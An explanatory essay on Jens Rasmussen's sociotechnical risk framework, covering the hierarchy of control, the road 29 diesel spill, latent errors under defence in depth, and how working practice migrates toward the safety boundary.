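# Rasmussen's sociotechnical risk framework and the migration of organizations toward safety boundaries

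## Why Rasmussen stopped explaining accidents by human error

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018) presented a framework for explaining major accidents in hazardous activities such as chemical production, shipping and nuclear power. He looked at the sociotechnical system, meaning the people, organizations, rules and equipment that together produce an accident or prevent one, whereas investigators usually looked for the person who had made the mistake. He argued that large accidents grow out of the ordinary work of many people who never meet, each adapting to pressure on cost and time. He came to this view after some 35 years of research, most of it spent looking for causes closer to the machinery.

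### From reactor instruments to regulation

Rasmussen joined Risø, the research establishment of Denmark's Atomic Energy Commission, in 1956 and headed its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987, according to Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen's memorial tribute for the US National Academy of Engineering. Risø ran research reactors, and the electronics group worked on the reliability of their instruments. Kant (2016) writes in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* that engineers of the time treated reliability as a property of equipment and considered a component reliable if it kept doing what its designers intended.

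In 1962 Rasmussen and his colleague P. Timmermann studied safety systems with redundant channels, in which several instruments do the same job so that one can fail without harm. They found that engineers could make such systems extremely reliable with existing components, provided that repair and quality met certain conditions. But when Rasmussen's group compared its designs with records of real accidents, it found that most of the problems lay outside the safety equipment.

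Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, reviewed 29 serious accidents that the journal *Nuclear Safety* had reported between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen had happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants treating radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material. Human action had started about three quarters of them, but simple slips, such as a hand on the wrong switch, were essential to only three, presumably because designers had foreseen such slips and guarded against them. Most of the accidents began during non-routine work such as first start-up, experiments or maintenance, when the operators could not tell what state the plant was in. Rasmussen judged that in nearly every case they could have chosen the right action and carried it out if they had known the plant's state. He cautioned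 that 29 complicated cases allow only general conclusions, and that those rest on subjective judgement.

One finding from that review anticipated Rasmussen's 1997 work. In about a third of the cases, operators had not followed a prescribed procedure. These procedures guarded against dangerous conditions that were rare and hard for an operator to notice. Since the precautions took effort and usually brought no visible benefit, operators tended to "improve" the procedures during normal work, which reduced the safety margin. Rasmussen reasoned that plants have operators partly because people adapt, so designers should first give them the information they need to adapt safely, rather than begin with stricter administrative control.

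That programme occupied the department for the next decade. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) describes a prototype digital console in a research reactor and field studies of technicians tracing faults in electronics and operators controlling a conventional power plant. It also covers analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in nuclear power and aviation. In 1983 Rasmussen summed up much of this work in a distinction that human factors courses still teach. People do familiar work by trained skill or by a stored rule, and they reason from their knowledge of the system only when the situation is new. In a 1976 report quoted by Kant, Rasmussen and J. R. Taylor wrote that "the human element is the imp of the system". Operators' inventiveness lets them rescue a plant from a fault nobody planned for, but it also makes their mistakes hard to predict.

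Operators, however, work under conditions that other people prepare, so the group began studying planners, and then managers' decision errors. The main problem there seemed to be how committed managers were to safety. Since governments try to influence that commitment through regulation, the researchers had to bring in experts on law. Rasmussen described this path as nearly a full circle, because he had begun with control engineering, moved through psychology and management research, and ended by applying the ideas of control engineering to a whole society.

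### The trouble with "human error"

While Rasmussen was studying operators, other engineers were trying to include them in reliability calculations. Alan Swain, who worked on the manufacture of nuclear weapons in the United States, developed a method that splits a task into elements and uses data on each element to estimate how likely a worker is to complete the whole task. In the simplest case, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of success for each element. If a procedure has twenty independent steps and workers perform each correctly 999 times in 1,000, they complete the procedure without error about 98% of the time. Rasmussen thought this method adequate for stable routines, including the maintenance of a plant's protective equipment, but it ran into difficulty with other work. Expert groups under the OECD worked on classifying and quantifying human error from 1977 to 1981, yet reliable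 data remained scarce. One reason was that analysts could count errors but struggled to define and count the occasions when someone could have made the same error and did not.

Rasmussen's deeper objection was to the method's need for a correct sequence of acts against which to judge what people do. Every job leaves open choices about means and timing. Whoever writes an instruction settles those choices by what seems rational to him, usually for one task taken alone, but the worker has several tasks in hand at once and meets local conditions that the writer did not foresee. For practical purposes, then, nobody follows rules to the letter. Rasmussen's illustration is the work-to-rule strike, in which civil servants slow an office to a crawl by obeying every regulation. This works only because the office normally depends on people departing from the regulations. Researchers had also repeatedly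 seen operators modify instructions in nuclear power plants, where work is about as tightly prescribed as it can be, and the violations looked quite rational given the workload and the time available.

An investigator who compares the last hours before an accident with the rulebook will almost certainly find somebody who broke a rule, and very often that person was doing what everyone on the site did. If crews depart from a procedure on nine shifts out of ten, for example, nine accidents out of ten will follow a departure, even if the departures have nothing to do with the accidents. Rasmussen was therefore not surprised that accident reviews so often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. He cites this range as common knowledge, without a count, though his own 1969 figure of three quarters falls within it. He had taken the 1969 figure as a reason to study what operators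 could see, but by 1997 he regarded such percentages as largely a product of how investigators look for causes.

A departure from procedure may still be what allowed an accident to happen, as it seems to have been in some of the 1969 cases. The argument is that an investigator can learn little from the departure alone without knowing how common it is on days when nothing goes wrong.

Rasmussen also objected that the root cause of an accident depends on where the analyst stops looking. Anyone who traces an accident backwards must stop at some point and call what they find there the root cause. Where they stop depends on their purpose, so an analyst who wants someone to punish will stop at a different point from one who wants to redesign the plant. Removing the root cause may also achieve little. Rasmussen wrote that if an extra safety measure had prevented the act that triggered the accident,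 some other act would very likely have triggered it at another time. No single accident report can confirm this, because nobody observes the accident that would have come later. The claim is persuasive only if one can show that the conditions for an accident had been building up for some time.

Rasmussen took encouragement from similar shifts in other fields. Economists first described how a rational person ought to decide. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman then catalogued the biases that lead real people to depart from that standard. Later researchers, including Gary Klein, dropped the standard and studied how experienced people make decisions on the job. Safety researchers had already defined correct procedures and catalogued errors, and Rasmussen wanted them to model next what people actually do and what shapes their behavior.

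### Safety as a control problem

Rasmussen's model starts from the hazardous process, the physical or technical activity that can hurt people or damage property if control of it fails, such as a chemical reaction in a vessel or a loaded ferry under way. Safety then means keeping that process within limits. Many people besides the operator act as controllers, including legislators, work planners and maintenance managers, because their decisions help keep the process within its limits or allow it to leave them.

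Control engineers distinguish open-loop from closed-loop control. In open-loop control, somebody makes a plan and assumes that events will follow it, as when a timer runs a heater for set hours whatever the temperature of the room. Closed-loop, or feedback, control measures the result and adjusts to it, as a thermostat does when it switches a heater according to the temperature. Rasmussen drew his own example from manufacturing, where firms had been moving from central plans based on last year's results to production that follows customers' orders as they arrive. Planning in advance copes only with the disturbances that the planners predicted. Feedback can cope with others, but it depends on good information: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A manager who issues a safety rule and assumes that people will follow it is using open-loop control. To close the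 loop, the manager must find out how people are actually doing the work and how near it comes to the limits of safe operation.

Hazardous plants also rely on defence in depth, several protective layers arranged so that no single failure causes an accident. Nuclear engineers adopted it from the beginning because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of fuel, so they could not learn from small-scale experiments. The approach is appealing because independent barriers rarely fail together. If three such barriers each fail once in a hundred demands, all three fail together once in a million.

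The design is attractive because the other barriers hold when someone bypasses one. Rasmussen saw that this is also a weakness, because nothing happens and nobody gets a warning. Whether the bypass is safe depends on the condition of the remaining barriers, which other departments or companies may be responsible for. The barriers are also not truly independent if everyone who maintains them is under the same pressure to save money. If that pressure raises each barrier's failure rate in the example tenfold, from one in a hundred to one in ten, the combined rate rises a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand.

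To represent this kind of behaviour, Rasmussen wanted to model constraints instead of sequences of acts. Task analysis specifies the correct way to do a job and records departures from it as errors. He wanted a model to describe the limits within which any way of doing the job is acceptable, and the pressures that influence which way people choose. He compared this to physics, where the behaviour of a gas can be described from its boundary conditions and gradients without following each molecule. He kept task analysis for work in which the technical system dictates nearly every step.

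### The dynamic society

Rasmussen thought that rules handed down from above may work well for managing risk in a stable society, where an analysis of a job stays valid for years. He argued that industrial societies were no longer stable in this sense, and he pointed to four changes.

Technology was changing faster than management, and much faster than legislation. Rasmussen borrowed a phrase from Savage and Appleton, who in 1988 had written of "second generation management applied to fifth generation technology" in manufacturing. When the levels of a system respond at different speeds, a rule may be out of date by the time it reaches the people it is for.

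Installations were also getting larger, which made the worst possible accident more severe. Before the public will accept a very large plant, its builders must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely. They can't do this by waiting for accidents and correcting the design after each one, so a model has to cover very rare conditions as well as normal operation.

Information technology, meanwhile, was coupling separate systems more tightly, so that an event in one affected the others more strongly and quickly. Rasmussen's example was the 1987 turbulence on Wall Street, in which computerized trading had played a part. Tighter coupling spreads the effects of a decision further and makes it harder to study one system in isolation or test a remedy on a small scale.

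The last change was aggressive competition, which led decision makers to focus on short-term financial results and survival rather than safety, welfare and the environment. Rasmussen recalled that after a ferry accident in Scandinavia, a marine safety official warned on television that safety at sea might decline because banks and investors were increasingly taking over from shipping professionals in running ships.

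Rasmussen supported all four changes with examples more than measurements, and how much weight readers give them will depend on the industry. Three years later, in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) gave a similar list and added deregulation and growing public concern. They concluded that hazards and the means of controlling them now change too often for companies to manage risk by responding to past accidents.

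A record of past errors is not much use to a manager or regulator in that position. Rasmussen's framework instead describes who controls the hazardous process, from the legislature down to the staff on shift, and what each of them knows about its actual state. It also explains why normal practice changes over time, and why it tends to move toward the point where control may be lost.

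## The chain of control from government to front-line work

Rasmussen placed everyone who helps control a hazard on one of six levels. People at each level interpret what they receive from above, add detail and pass the result down. They should also hear from below how the work is actually going. His 1997 diagram names the channels in both directions.

| Level | What people there send down | What they should receive from below |
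|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |
| Work | Direct effects on the hazardous process | The physical response of the process |

Legislators want safety, employment and a healthy balance of trade, and when they write a law, they decide how to rank these goals where they conflict. Their priorities change with the political climate and public awareness. Regulators, industry associations and trade unions turn the law into rules for particular kinds of workplaces and employees, and companies interpret those rules for their own equipment. Directors set policy and budgets under financial pressure from a changing market. Managers turn the policy into plans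 for staff whose skills and education also change over the years. At the bottom, engineers keep introducing new technology, which changes the work.

Suppose a law obliges chemical companies to prevent explosions. The regulator may require them to test relief valves, which let gas out before a vessel bursts. Directors decide how much to spend on maintenance, a manager schedules the test, and a technician carries it out with the tools and time available. If the valve sticks, the technician should log it. Managers who see several such entries should raise them in an operations review, and the company should report the problem to the regulator, which may eventually tighten the rule. Only the technician has seen the valve, so everyone else in the chain relies on written reports.

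People on the lower levels do more than fill in the details of orders from above. Rasmussen took this point from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that each level does a different kind of job and can hold back something the others need. For example, directors can withhold money for maintenance, and technicians can leave a stuck valve out of the log.

Commercial influence can also run against formal authority, so a chart of the regulatory hierarchy doesn't establish who has control in practice. Rasmussen used studies of tanker and ferry accidents to map the conflicts among the parties in shipping. Classification societies, which inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards, should act as a check on shipowners, but in his account the owners influenced the societies, and the two cooperated without adequately informing legislators. Competition in the depressed shipping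 market of the 1980s had neutralized insurers and national administrations, which might otherwise have pushed back.

### Following one hazard through the levels

Researchers usually study one level at a time. Lawyers and political scientists look at legislation, sociologists at companies, psychologists at operators and engineers at equipment. Rasmussen called the usual research on the upper levels "horizontal" because it generalizes across industries, for instance by sending the same questionnaire to many kinds of organization. He saw the same approach in business schools, which treated management as one profession whether the manager ran a hospital, a factory or a bank.

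Rasmussen wanted "vertical" studies, which follow one type of hazard from the legislature down to the physical process. The information a controller needs depends on the hazard. The head of an ammonia plant needs to know about pressures and temperatures, and the head of a ferry company about loading and stability, but a general theory of good management covers neither. Researchers doing "horizontal" studies, which examine each level separately, may also find every level competent and miss a failure in communication between them. Rasmussen admitted that vertical research suits universities poorly. It needs experts from several disciplines who also know the industry, but tenure and promotion committees reward single-author papers in the journals of one discipline.

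A vertical study also shows how far management and the law lag behind technology. Rasmussen cites the legal scholar Michael Baram's estimate that American regulators typically need 6 to 10 years to develop adequate prescriptive rules, which specify exactly what a company must do. A company that replaces its process every three years will be on its third or fourth generation of equipment by the time a rule written for the first takes effect. Managers will have reorganized the work in the meantime, perhaps around the old rule. The estimate dates from 1996 and can't be generalized to all regulators, but the mismatch arises wherever rule-making takes longer than a generation of equipment lasts.

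### From detailed rules to general duties

One response is to write laws that specify results. The general duty clause of American workplace safety law requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to kill or seriously harm employees, but largely lets them decide how. Rasmussen credited the clause with greatly strengthening the regulator's ability to protect workers, and he saw a wider trend toward such laws. Rasmussen and Svedung found this trend in American rules on chemical plants, transport accidents and food contamination, and in how the Swedish government managed its agencies.

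Rasmussen saw legislation that sets general duties as a form of feedback control. He and Svedung compare this approach to launching a target-seeking missile. Whoever launches it only has to specify the target and know that the missile is fast and manoeuvrable enough to catch it. Similarly, the legislature need not foresee every disturbance, but it depends heavily on the company's ability to find its own way to the goal.

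Under general duties, companies have to identify their hazards, work out their own methods, check the results and correct what goes wrong. Critics worried that such duties would be too loose to enforce, so governments typically also required companies to document how they met these duties and to disclose the documents to the agency, local officials and the people at risk. Rasmussen expected the separate safety department to become obsolete because managers would have to weigh safety in their ordinary decisions about production. This makes safety part of the important decisions, but it also leaves the trade-off between safety and production to people who are responsible for costs.

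The theory assumed that companies would use their freedom to write rules that were effective, suited their production and were easier to accept because no outsider had imposed them. Rasmussen and Svedung write that companies were unsure what would satisfy a broadly worded duty, and many responded with detailed internal rules, so their employees faced more prescription than before. Companies also hired lawyers and public relations staff to handle pressure from the people who read the disclosures, and fear of lawsuits distorted spending on risk management. These responses suggest that a company can turn a general duty back into the rule-following it was meant to replace, though the book gives no figures for how common they were.

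### Questions for every controller

To study a particular hazard, an analyst first has to identify who controls it. One way is to use Rasmussen and Svedung's AcciMap, a diagram that places the decisions behind an accident on the levels of the hierarchy. The analyst then works out which part of the activity each person controls and who communicates with whom. Rasmussen and Svedung recommend using interviews to tabulate the messages people actually exchange, because the groups that work together may differ from those on the organization chart.

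Each controller needs objectives they can act on. A maintenance planner can schedule "test each relief valve every six months" but not "protect the public." Because a broad goal can be met in many ways, people at every level reinterpret it. Rasmussen found that the criteria people actually work to are often implicit in local practice and hard to make explicit, so an analyst can't rely on policy documents to identify them.

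Controllers also need to know the actual state of what they control, and Rasmussen's measuring channel supplies this information. If a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too high, the room will stay five degrees too cold, and neither a more powerful heater nor a tighter temperature tolerance will fix it. The information must also be comparable with the objective. A manager who has to keep a vessel below a certain pressure cannot do much with a report that operations are normal.

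*Safety concerns at Ontario Hydro* (Lee and Vicente, 1998) describes a Canadian electricity company that decided to shut down 7 of its 20 nuclear plants, at an estimated cost of 8 billion Canadian dollars, because inadequate management had let safety fall to a minimally acceptable level. There had been no major accident. During field research at the company's Pickering station, Vicente learned that the flowmeters on the emergency core injection system, which supplies cooling water, showed flow when there was none. According to the staff, the meters had never worked properly. On some units nobody had reported them as faulty, and the emergency procedures still told operators to use them to confirm that water was flowing. Operators had instructions to check other meters instead, but the researchers did not know whether anyone had written these instructions down. Vicente had gone to Pickering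 to study something else and relied partly on what people told him, so his account is an illustration rather than an audit of the station.

People higher up use incident reports to monitor safety, and Lee and Vicente identify three weaknesses in them. Staff file the reports voluntarily and may not do so if they expect blame. The reports arrive only after safety has declined. They may also concern the wrong hazards, because minor incidents and catastrophes can have different causes. Lee and Vicente therefore also recommend periodic assessments of equipment, procedures and working conditions, though assessors can find only the kinds of deterioration they know to look for.

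Rasmussen and Svedung propose measuring safety as the margin between how people are running a plant and the conditions its designers assumed when they judged it safe. Managers could then watch the margin shrink without waiting for an incident. The method works only if the designers defined those conditions adequately. Rasmussen and Svedung found that even when designers had done so, the information often existed somewhere in the industry but had not reached the managers who needed it.

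Competence covers both formal knowledge and practical skill. A competent controller understands the hazard, knows which actions affect it and knows how it will respond. Controllers must also judge what their colleagues know, since experienced people tell one another only what they think the other doesn't know. Rasmussen and Svedung cite Andrew Hopkins's study of the Moura coal mine in Australia, which exploded after managers had fallen into unsafe habits of decision-making. Senior managers paid little attention to their deputies' written reports because they expected to hear anything important by word of mouth. When the managers decided to seal a section of the mine earlier than planned, nobody told the miners. The manager assumed they had heard informally.

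Rasmussen and Svedung examine controllers' commitment to safety through planning horizons. Management answers to shareholders for the annual report, a young chief executive may plan a career a few years ahead, and the company's financial plans cover about a decade. Risk managers may have to plan for an average of 10,000 to 100,000 years between major accidents at one installation. Rasmussen and Svedung were not surprised that managers neglect this requirement in a financial crisis. The book describes managers as "running risk, not taking risk". Even committed managers may not notice that a routine scheduling decision affects safety.

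### Three strategies for three sizes of accident

How a controller can learn the limits of safe operation depends on the hazard. Rasmussen distinguished three strategies according to how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does. In a mature society, more harmful accidents happen less often, because people tolerate small accidents at a much higher rate than large ones.

Falls, cuts and similar injuries at work are frequent and come from many different activities. Companies can manage them with an empirical strategy, counting the injuries that lead to lost working time and checking whether a change in practice reduces the number. Hotel fires, train collisions and aircraft crashes are less frequent, and each comes from a fairly well-defined hazard. Rasmussen called the strategy for these accidents evolutionary, because investigators study the latest major accident and designers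 add protection against a repeat. Over decades, these added protections have formed several lines of defence.

Nuclear plants and some chemical plants need an analytical strategy because their designers can't wait to learn from accidents. If the acceptable average is one major accident per plant every 10,000 years, a hundred plants will together have about one per century. That is far too few to guide a design, and the technology would change before enough accidents had occurred. A single accident would also do unacceptable harm. Engineers therefore use probabilistic risk analysis, which combines the failure rates of the individual defences to estimate how often all of them will fail together.

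That coincidence is too rare to measure, but operators can measure the barriers' individual failure rates. Suppose a company has twenty barriers that should each fail once in a hundred demands. If it tests all of them every month, it should see two or three failures in 240 tests a year. Twenty-four failures would show that the rate had risen tenfold. The assumptions in the analysis thus become a specification for daily operation, and the predicted risk means little unless someone checks that they still hold.

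The predictions can be unreliable. Rasmussen and Svedung report a benchmark test in which the research centre at Ispra, in Italy, compared risk analyses from several European institutes. The results differed by orders of magnitude, largely because the institutes modelled human performance differently. Rasmussen and Svedung argue that once a plant is running, its managers can measure how people perform and no longer have to predict it. That makes the analysis a more reliable guide to operation, but it also makes the plant more dependent on its measuring channels.

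Most workplaces need more than one strategy for controlling hazards. A chemical company can manage falls and cuts by counting them, but it can't judge from a good injury record how close a reactor is to running out of control. In the transport of dangerous goods, the hazard is well known, but the effects of a spill depend on the weather, the terrain and what lies downhill. So controllers mainly have to remove the causes of spills and rely on the emergency services if one happens.

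### The diesel truck on road 29

Rasmussen's example is a Swedish road accident, which he and Svedung later described in more detail. On the morning of 18 January 1994, a truck and trailer were carrying 30 tons of diesel oil along road 29 in Blekinge county. The narrow, winding road follows a stream, the Mieån. It had been snowing heavily for an hour and a half when the driver saw another truck blocking the way and tried to stop. The trailer slid into the ditch, tipped over and hit a boulder, spilling about 15 cubic metres of oil. Rescuers caught most of it in a marsh, but some reached the stream and, four days later, the water intake of Karlshamn, a municipality of 28,000 people 25 kilometres away. In the 1997 diagram, this route is simplified to a spill into a drinking-water reservoir.

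The driver was going too fast for the conditions. Rasmussen's list of controllers also includes many others whom a search for human error could miss. National politicians set transport policy and budgets. Regulators wrote the rules for roads, tanks and dangerous goods. A supplier designed a tank that didn't withstand the boulder. Regional and local officials planned the road and its upkeep. The haulage company scheduled the delivery, and the driver chose his speed and, as far as the schedule allowed, his road.

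Most of these people had sensible objectives. The diagram links the tank's design to cost-effectiveness, the haulier's practice to competition, and road maintenance to staffing and budgets. None of these concerns the water supply, but the regional government did have an objective that concerned it. In December 1993, the month before the accident, its report on routes for dangerous goods called for prompt safety measures on this stretch of road.

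Officials at that level had long discussed the danger and had included it in land-use plans, rescue plans and the municipality's risk analysis. About 200 vehicles a day carried dangerous goods past the stream, yet nobody had cleared the boulders from the roadside, and the speed limit was 90 kilometres an hour, with 70 in places. What a county official knows can help a driver only if it leads to a lower speed limit, a ban or a different route. Rasmussen and Svedung do not record whether the haulier knew of the December report. A crew had salted the road at 9:15 that morning, but it was still slippery at 10:30, and the driver had little way of judging its condition except by what he could see and feel from the cab.

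Judging competence would require knowing whether the driver had learned how far a loaded trailer slides on snow, and whether the person who scheduled the trip knew that the road ran beside a town's water supply. The diagram includes competence and education as influences but doesn't show that either person lacked them. Commitment is just as hard to judge from outside. The regional government had asked for improvements, but somebody had to pay for them, and a haulier who took a longer route would have had higher costs than competitors who didn't.

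The controllers did better after the spill. The alarm went out 39 minutes after the accident. Once the rescue team arrived, its leader informed the municipality's political and technical leaders and the owners of two fish farms downstream. In the days before the oil arrived, the municipality laid pipes from a lake 2.4 kilometres from the waterworks, and it drew its water from the lake for two months. The accident still cost about 10 million Swedish kronor.

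Rasmussen and Svedung caution that they drew such maps to find decisions that somebody could improve, and did not judge them by how truthfully they represented the facts. The links between national policy and the accident are therefore possible places for change, but have not been proved to be causes. Even so, examining them can reveal remedies that an inquiry into the driver would miss. Keeping tankers off that stretch of road would have protected the stream from this load whatever the driver's speed, and the haulier's schedulers and the authorities above them were best placed to arrange it.

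## Why practice migrates toward the safety boundary

The hierarchy of control shows who keeps a hazardous process within its limits at a given time. Rasmussen drew a second diagram in 1997 to explain why that control tends to weaken over the years. In it, he modeled working practice much as a physicist models a gas.

### Three boundaries and two gradients

The diagram represents a space of possible ways to do a job. A maintenance crew, for instance, can test a pump every week or every month, with two people or one, from the written procedure or from memory. Each combination has its own cost, effort and margin of safety.

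Three boundaries enclose the ways of working that an organization can sustain. Work beyond the boundary of economic failure costs more than the organization can afford, and work beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload is more than staff can or will do. The third is the safety boundary, which Rasmussen called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. People who cross it may lose control of the hazardous process, and an accident may follow if they can't get back.

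Targets and rules still leave people many ways of working inside these boundaries. People choose among them as they go, according to how tiring, costly or risky each seems, and sometimes for the pleasure of trying something new. Local conditions also change from day to day, so people keep modifying what they do. Rasmussen compared these variations to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas.

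Two steady pressures, or gradients, give changes in practice a direction. Without them, random variation would, on average, leave practice where it started. Management creates a cost gradient through budgets and schedules. Workers discover an effort gradient as they try different ways of working and learn which are easier.

Suppose a crew skips the second reading of a gauge one busy afternoon and finishes twenty minutes early. Nothing goes wrong, so the crew does it again, and a manager who sees the shorter times may plan next month's work around them. Later, somebody adds a check that takes an extra twenty minutes, and the crew soon drops it. Each change is small and reasonable, but over a year the crew keeps only the ones that save time.

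The two pressures partly conflict. A manager can cut costs by giving the same work to fewer people, which moves practice toward the workload boundary. If staff ask for more colleagues and get them, practice moves toward economic failure. Spending less time on precautions often saves both money and effort, so managers and staff can both accept it. The two arrows in the diagram therefore combine to push practice toward the safety boundary.

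Companies also get earlier warning of the economic and workload boundaries than of the safety boundary. They see rising costs in their accounts, and overworked staff complain or resign. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a post about the diagram on the blog Surfing Complexity, notes that practice generally can't reach these two boundaries because the pressures push away from them. Companies do go bankrupt, but managers usually see it coming and try to prevent it.

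The post contrasts this with a model by another safety researcher, David Woods, in which a system can handle a certain range of conditions and crossing any edge of that range can cause an accident. Woods's model seems to fit exhaustion better, since an overworked crew can lose control of a process without dropping any precautions.

Someone has to supply the pressure that pushes practice back from the safety boundary. Safety campaigns can do this, and Rasmussen called their effect a counter-gradient. In the diagram, they lead people to perceive a limit short of the real boundary. The space between the two is the error margin, within which people can make a mistake without losing control.

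This argument depends on an assumption built into the diagram, that cheaper and easier ways of working tend to lie nearer the safety boundary. Some don't, since a well-maintained pump is both safer and cheaper to run than one that keeps breaking down. In 1986 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an American nuclear industry association, argued that a plant's availability, the share of time it is able to run, is an indirect index of its safety, because poor availability usually comes from defective equipment, operations or regulation. Rasmussen replied in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* (1989) that high availability is necessary for safety but not sufficient. His assumption is most plausible for precautions against rare events, which take time every week and almost never bring a visible benefit.

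Rasmussen did not regard this kind of adaptation as misconduct. People develop skill by experimenting with how they work, and companies have to streamline their operations to survive competition. Research on organizations with unusually good safety records suggested that their reliability also came from staff who reorganized their own work as conditions changed. He concluded that such adaptation "neither can, nor should be avoided". He claimed only that behaviour would "very likely" migrate where the gradients were strong.

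### How defence in depth hides the movement

People can work reliably near a limit if they see their mistakes at once and can correct them. Rasmussen gave the example of driving through Paris in the rush hour. Defence in depth removes this feedback. A technician who leaves a standby pump switched off after a test sees no change in the plant, since the main pump is still running. The fault stays hidden until somebody inspects the pump or needs it. Rasmussen called this kind of fault a latent error.

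Latent errors make an accident much more likely because they can overlap. If three independent defences are each out of action 1% of the time, all three are out at once one millionth of the time. At 20% each, this rises to 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is 8,000 times as often.

| Time each defence is down | Time all three are down together | Equivalent per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
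| 1% | 0.0001% | About half a minute | – |
| 5% | 0.0125% | About 1 hour | 125 times |
| 10% | 0.1% | About 9 hours | 1,000 times |
| 20% | 0.8% | About 70 hours | 8,000 times |

This can happen even if staff make no more mistakes than before. If somebody accidentally disables each defence once a year and a colleague finds the fault in just under four days, each defence is down 1% of the time. If the company cuts back on inspections and each fault lasts ten weeks, that rises to about 20%.

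Rasmussen therefore expected more benefit from finding latent errors sooner than from making them rarer. Mathematically, halving how long errors last has the same effect as halving how often they occur. He preferred earlier detection because managers can decide how soon somebody checks for errors, even though people will go on adapting their work and making mistakes.

During those 70 hours, the plant may run normally. An accident also needs a disturbance, such as a leak or an operator's slip, and the defences may have stopped the same disturbance many times before. An investigator will see the slip most clearly because it came last. Rasmussen noted that investigations often conclude that the accident had been "waiting for its release".

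The table's figures are still calculated as if the defences fail independently, which is unlikely when they share the same cost pressure. Suppose money is plentiful for half the year and every defence works throughout. In the other half, money is short and each defence is down 40% of the time. Each is still down 20% of the time over the whole year, but all three are down together for 6.4% of the lean half, or 3.2% of the year, which is four times the figure for independent failures. A manager who looks only at each defence's annual record will not see this increase.

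Hidden faults also change what is safe for people who have done nothing differently. A storage tank might have an alarm that warns of overfilling, an automatic valve that stops the flow and a wall that contains a spill. An operator can reasonably fill the tank while the alarm is out of service if the valve and the wall are sound. But if the maintenance department has postponed repairing the valve and contractors have opened a gap in the wall, a moment's inattention can cause a spill that leaves the site. The operator is working as before and may have no way of knowing that others have used up the safety margin. Rasmussen saw this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge.

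Rasmussen and Svedung wrote that each person's safe limit shifts as others use up safety margin to get through a business crisis. A fixed limit in an operating manual can therefore be wrong by the time someone relies on it. Rasmussen and Svedung thought a company should ideally keep a "live" risk analysis that continually recalculated the remaining margin and showed it to everyone whose decisions affected it.

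A company can also set up a separate safety department to look for gaps in its defences, but Rasmussen thought economic pressure would weaken this as well. If the department succeeds, no accident happens, so it has no visible results to point to when the company needs to save money. He predicted that such departments would be among the first to suffer.

### The operating point and the marginal boundary

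*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) adapted the diagram to patient safety. In its version, an organization's current practice is a single operating point that moves continually as conditions change. The risk of an accident falls as the point gets further from the safety boundary.

Nobody knows exactly where that boundary is, so organizations settle on a limit short of it and treat that limit as the edge of acceptable practice. Cook and Rasmussen called this limit the marginal boundary. Staff who cross it on purpose violate the organization's norms. If staff notice they have crossed it by accident, they try to get back immediately and often call the episode a near miss.

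The gradients keep practice close to the marginal boundary, because working far inside it is expensive or tiring. They also lead people to test the boundary, which Cook and Rasmussen called "flirting with the margin". Suppose a haulage company allows its drivers nine hours at the wheel. One evening a dispatcher lets a driver do ten so that a delivery arrives on time, and nothing happens. After several months of such evenings, ten hours is normal and only eleven has to be discussed. The marginal boundary has moved outwards, a process Cook and Rasmussen called marginal creep. A driver who would once have reported a ten-hour shift no longer sees anything to report, so the number of recorded near misses may fall while the risk is rising.

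A painful accident that becomes public usually moves the marginal boundary back inwards in a single step. During long periods without one, the boundary tends to creep outwards again. A good safety record can therefore contribute to its own decline, because people are rarely reminded why the limit was there and have often crossed it without harm.

How far and how fast the operating point can move matters as much as its distance from the safety boundary. An organization near the boundary can avoid accidents as long as its movements stay small, while one further away may still have an accident if a sudden shift carries it across.

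Cook and Rasmussen used this distinction to describe high-reliability organizations, which work with serious hazards and have few accidents. These organizations keep their marginal boundary fairly fixed and deliberately restrict how the operating point moves. Their staff also share an accurate view of where that point is, so when an accident happens, they have often foreseen it. In low-reliability organizations, staff disagree about how close they are to the edge, and accidents astonish them.

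The paper takes its title from nuclear power slang. A steam boiler normally contains both water and steam, and the steam acts as a cushion because it compresses easily. If the boiler fills completely with water, or "goes solid", its behaviour changes abruptly and it becomes hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen applied the phrase to organizations that have lost their slack, such as a hospital with every bed full. Slack lets one department absorb another's delay. Without it, the departments become tightly coupled, and a minor event in one can determine what the others can do.

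In the model, this makes the movements of the operating point larger. If the point is ten steps from the safety boundary and moves one step a day, it takes at least ten days to get there, and somebody may notice on the way. If it moves five steps a day, it can reach the boundary in two days.

Removing slack is also a common way to save money. A full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so its finances may improve as long as it avoids an expensive accident. Cost pressure can therefore increase risk both by moving practice closer to the boundary and by making its movements larger once it is there.

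Representing an organization as a single operating point is a considerable simplification. A hospital may have a careful pharmacy and overstretched operating theatres, and a single point cannot represent both. Cook and Rasmussen also offered no way to measure the point's position. They observed that people working on safety at the time tried to weaken or oppose the gradients, move the marginal boundary inwards, or move the safety boundary outwards. Hardly anyone was trying to locate the operating point or make its movements smaller.

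### Wider margins, campaigns or visible limits

Engineers usually respond to a hazard by widening the margin between normal work and the point where people lose control. Rasmussen expected people to use up much of the gain. A driver with better brakes can drive faster or follow more closely, and Rasmussen cited studies that had found such compensation with anti-lock brakes and bicycle paths. Cook and Rasmussen quote Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", according to which "every system always operates at its capacity" and people stretch it again after each improvement. Supporters of information technology in hospitals hoped that it would move the safety boundary outwards, but Cook and Rasmussen thought marginal creep might offset the benefit. They also expected the technology to couple departments more closely.

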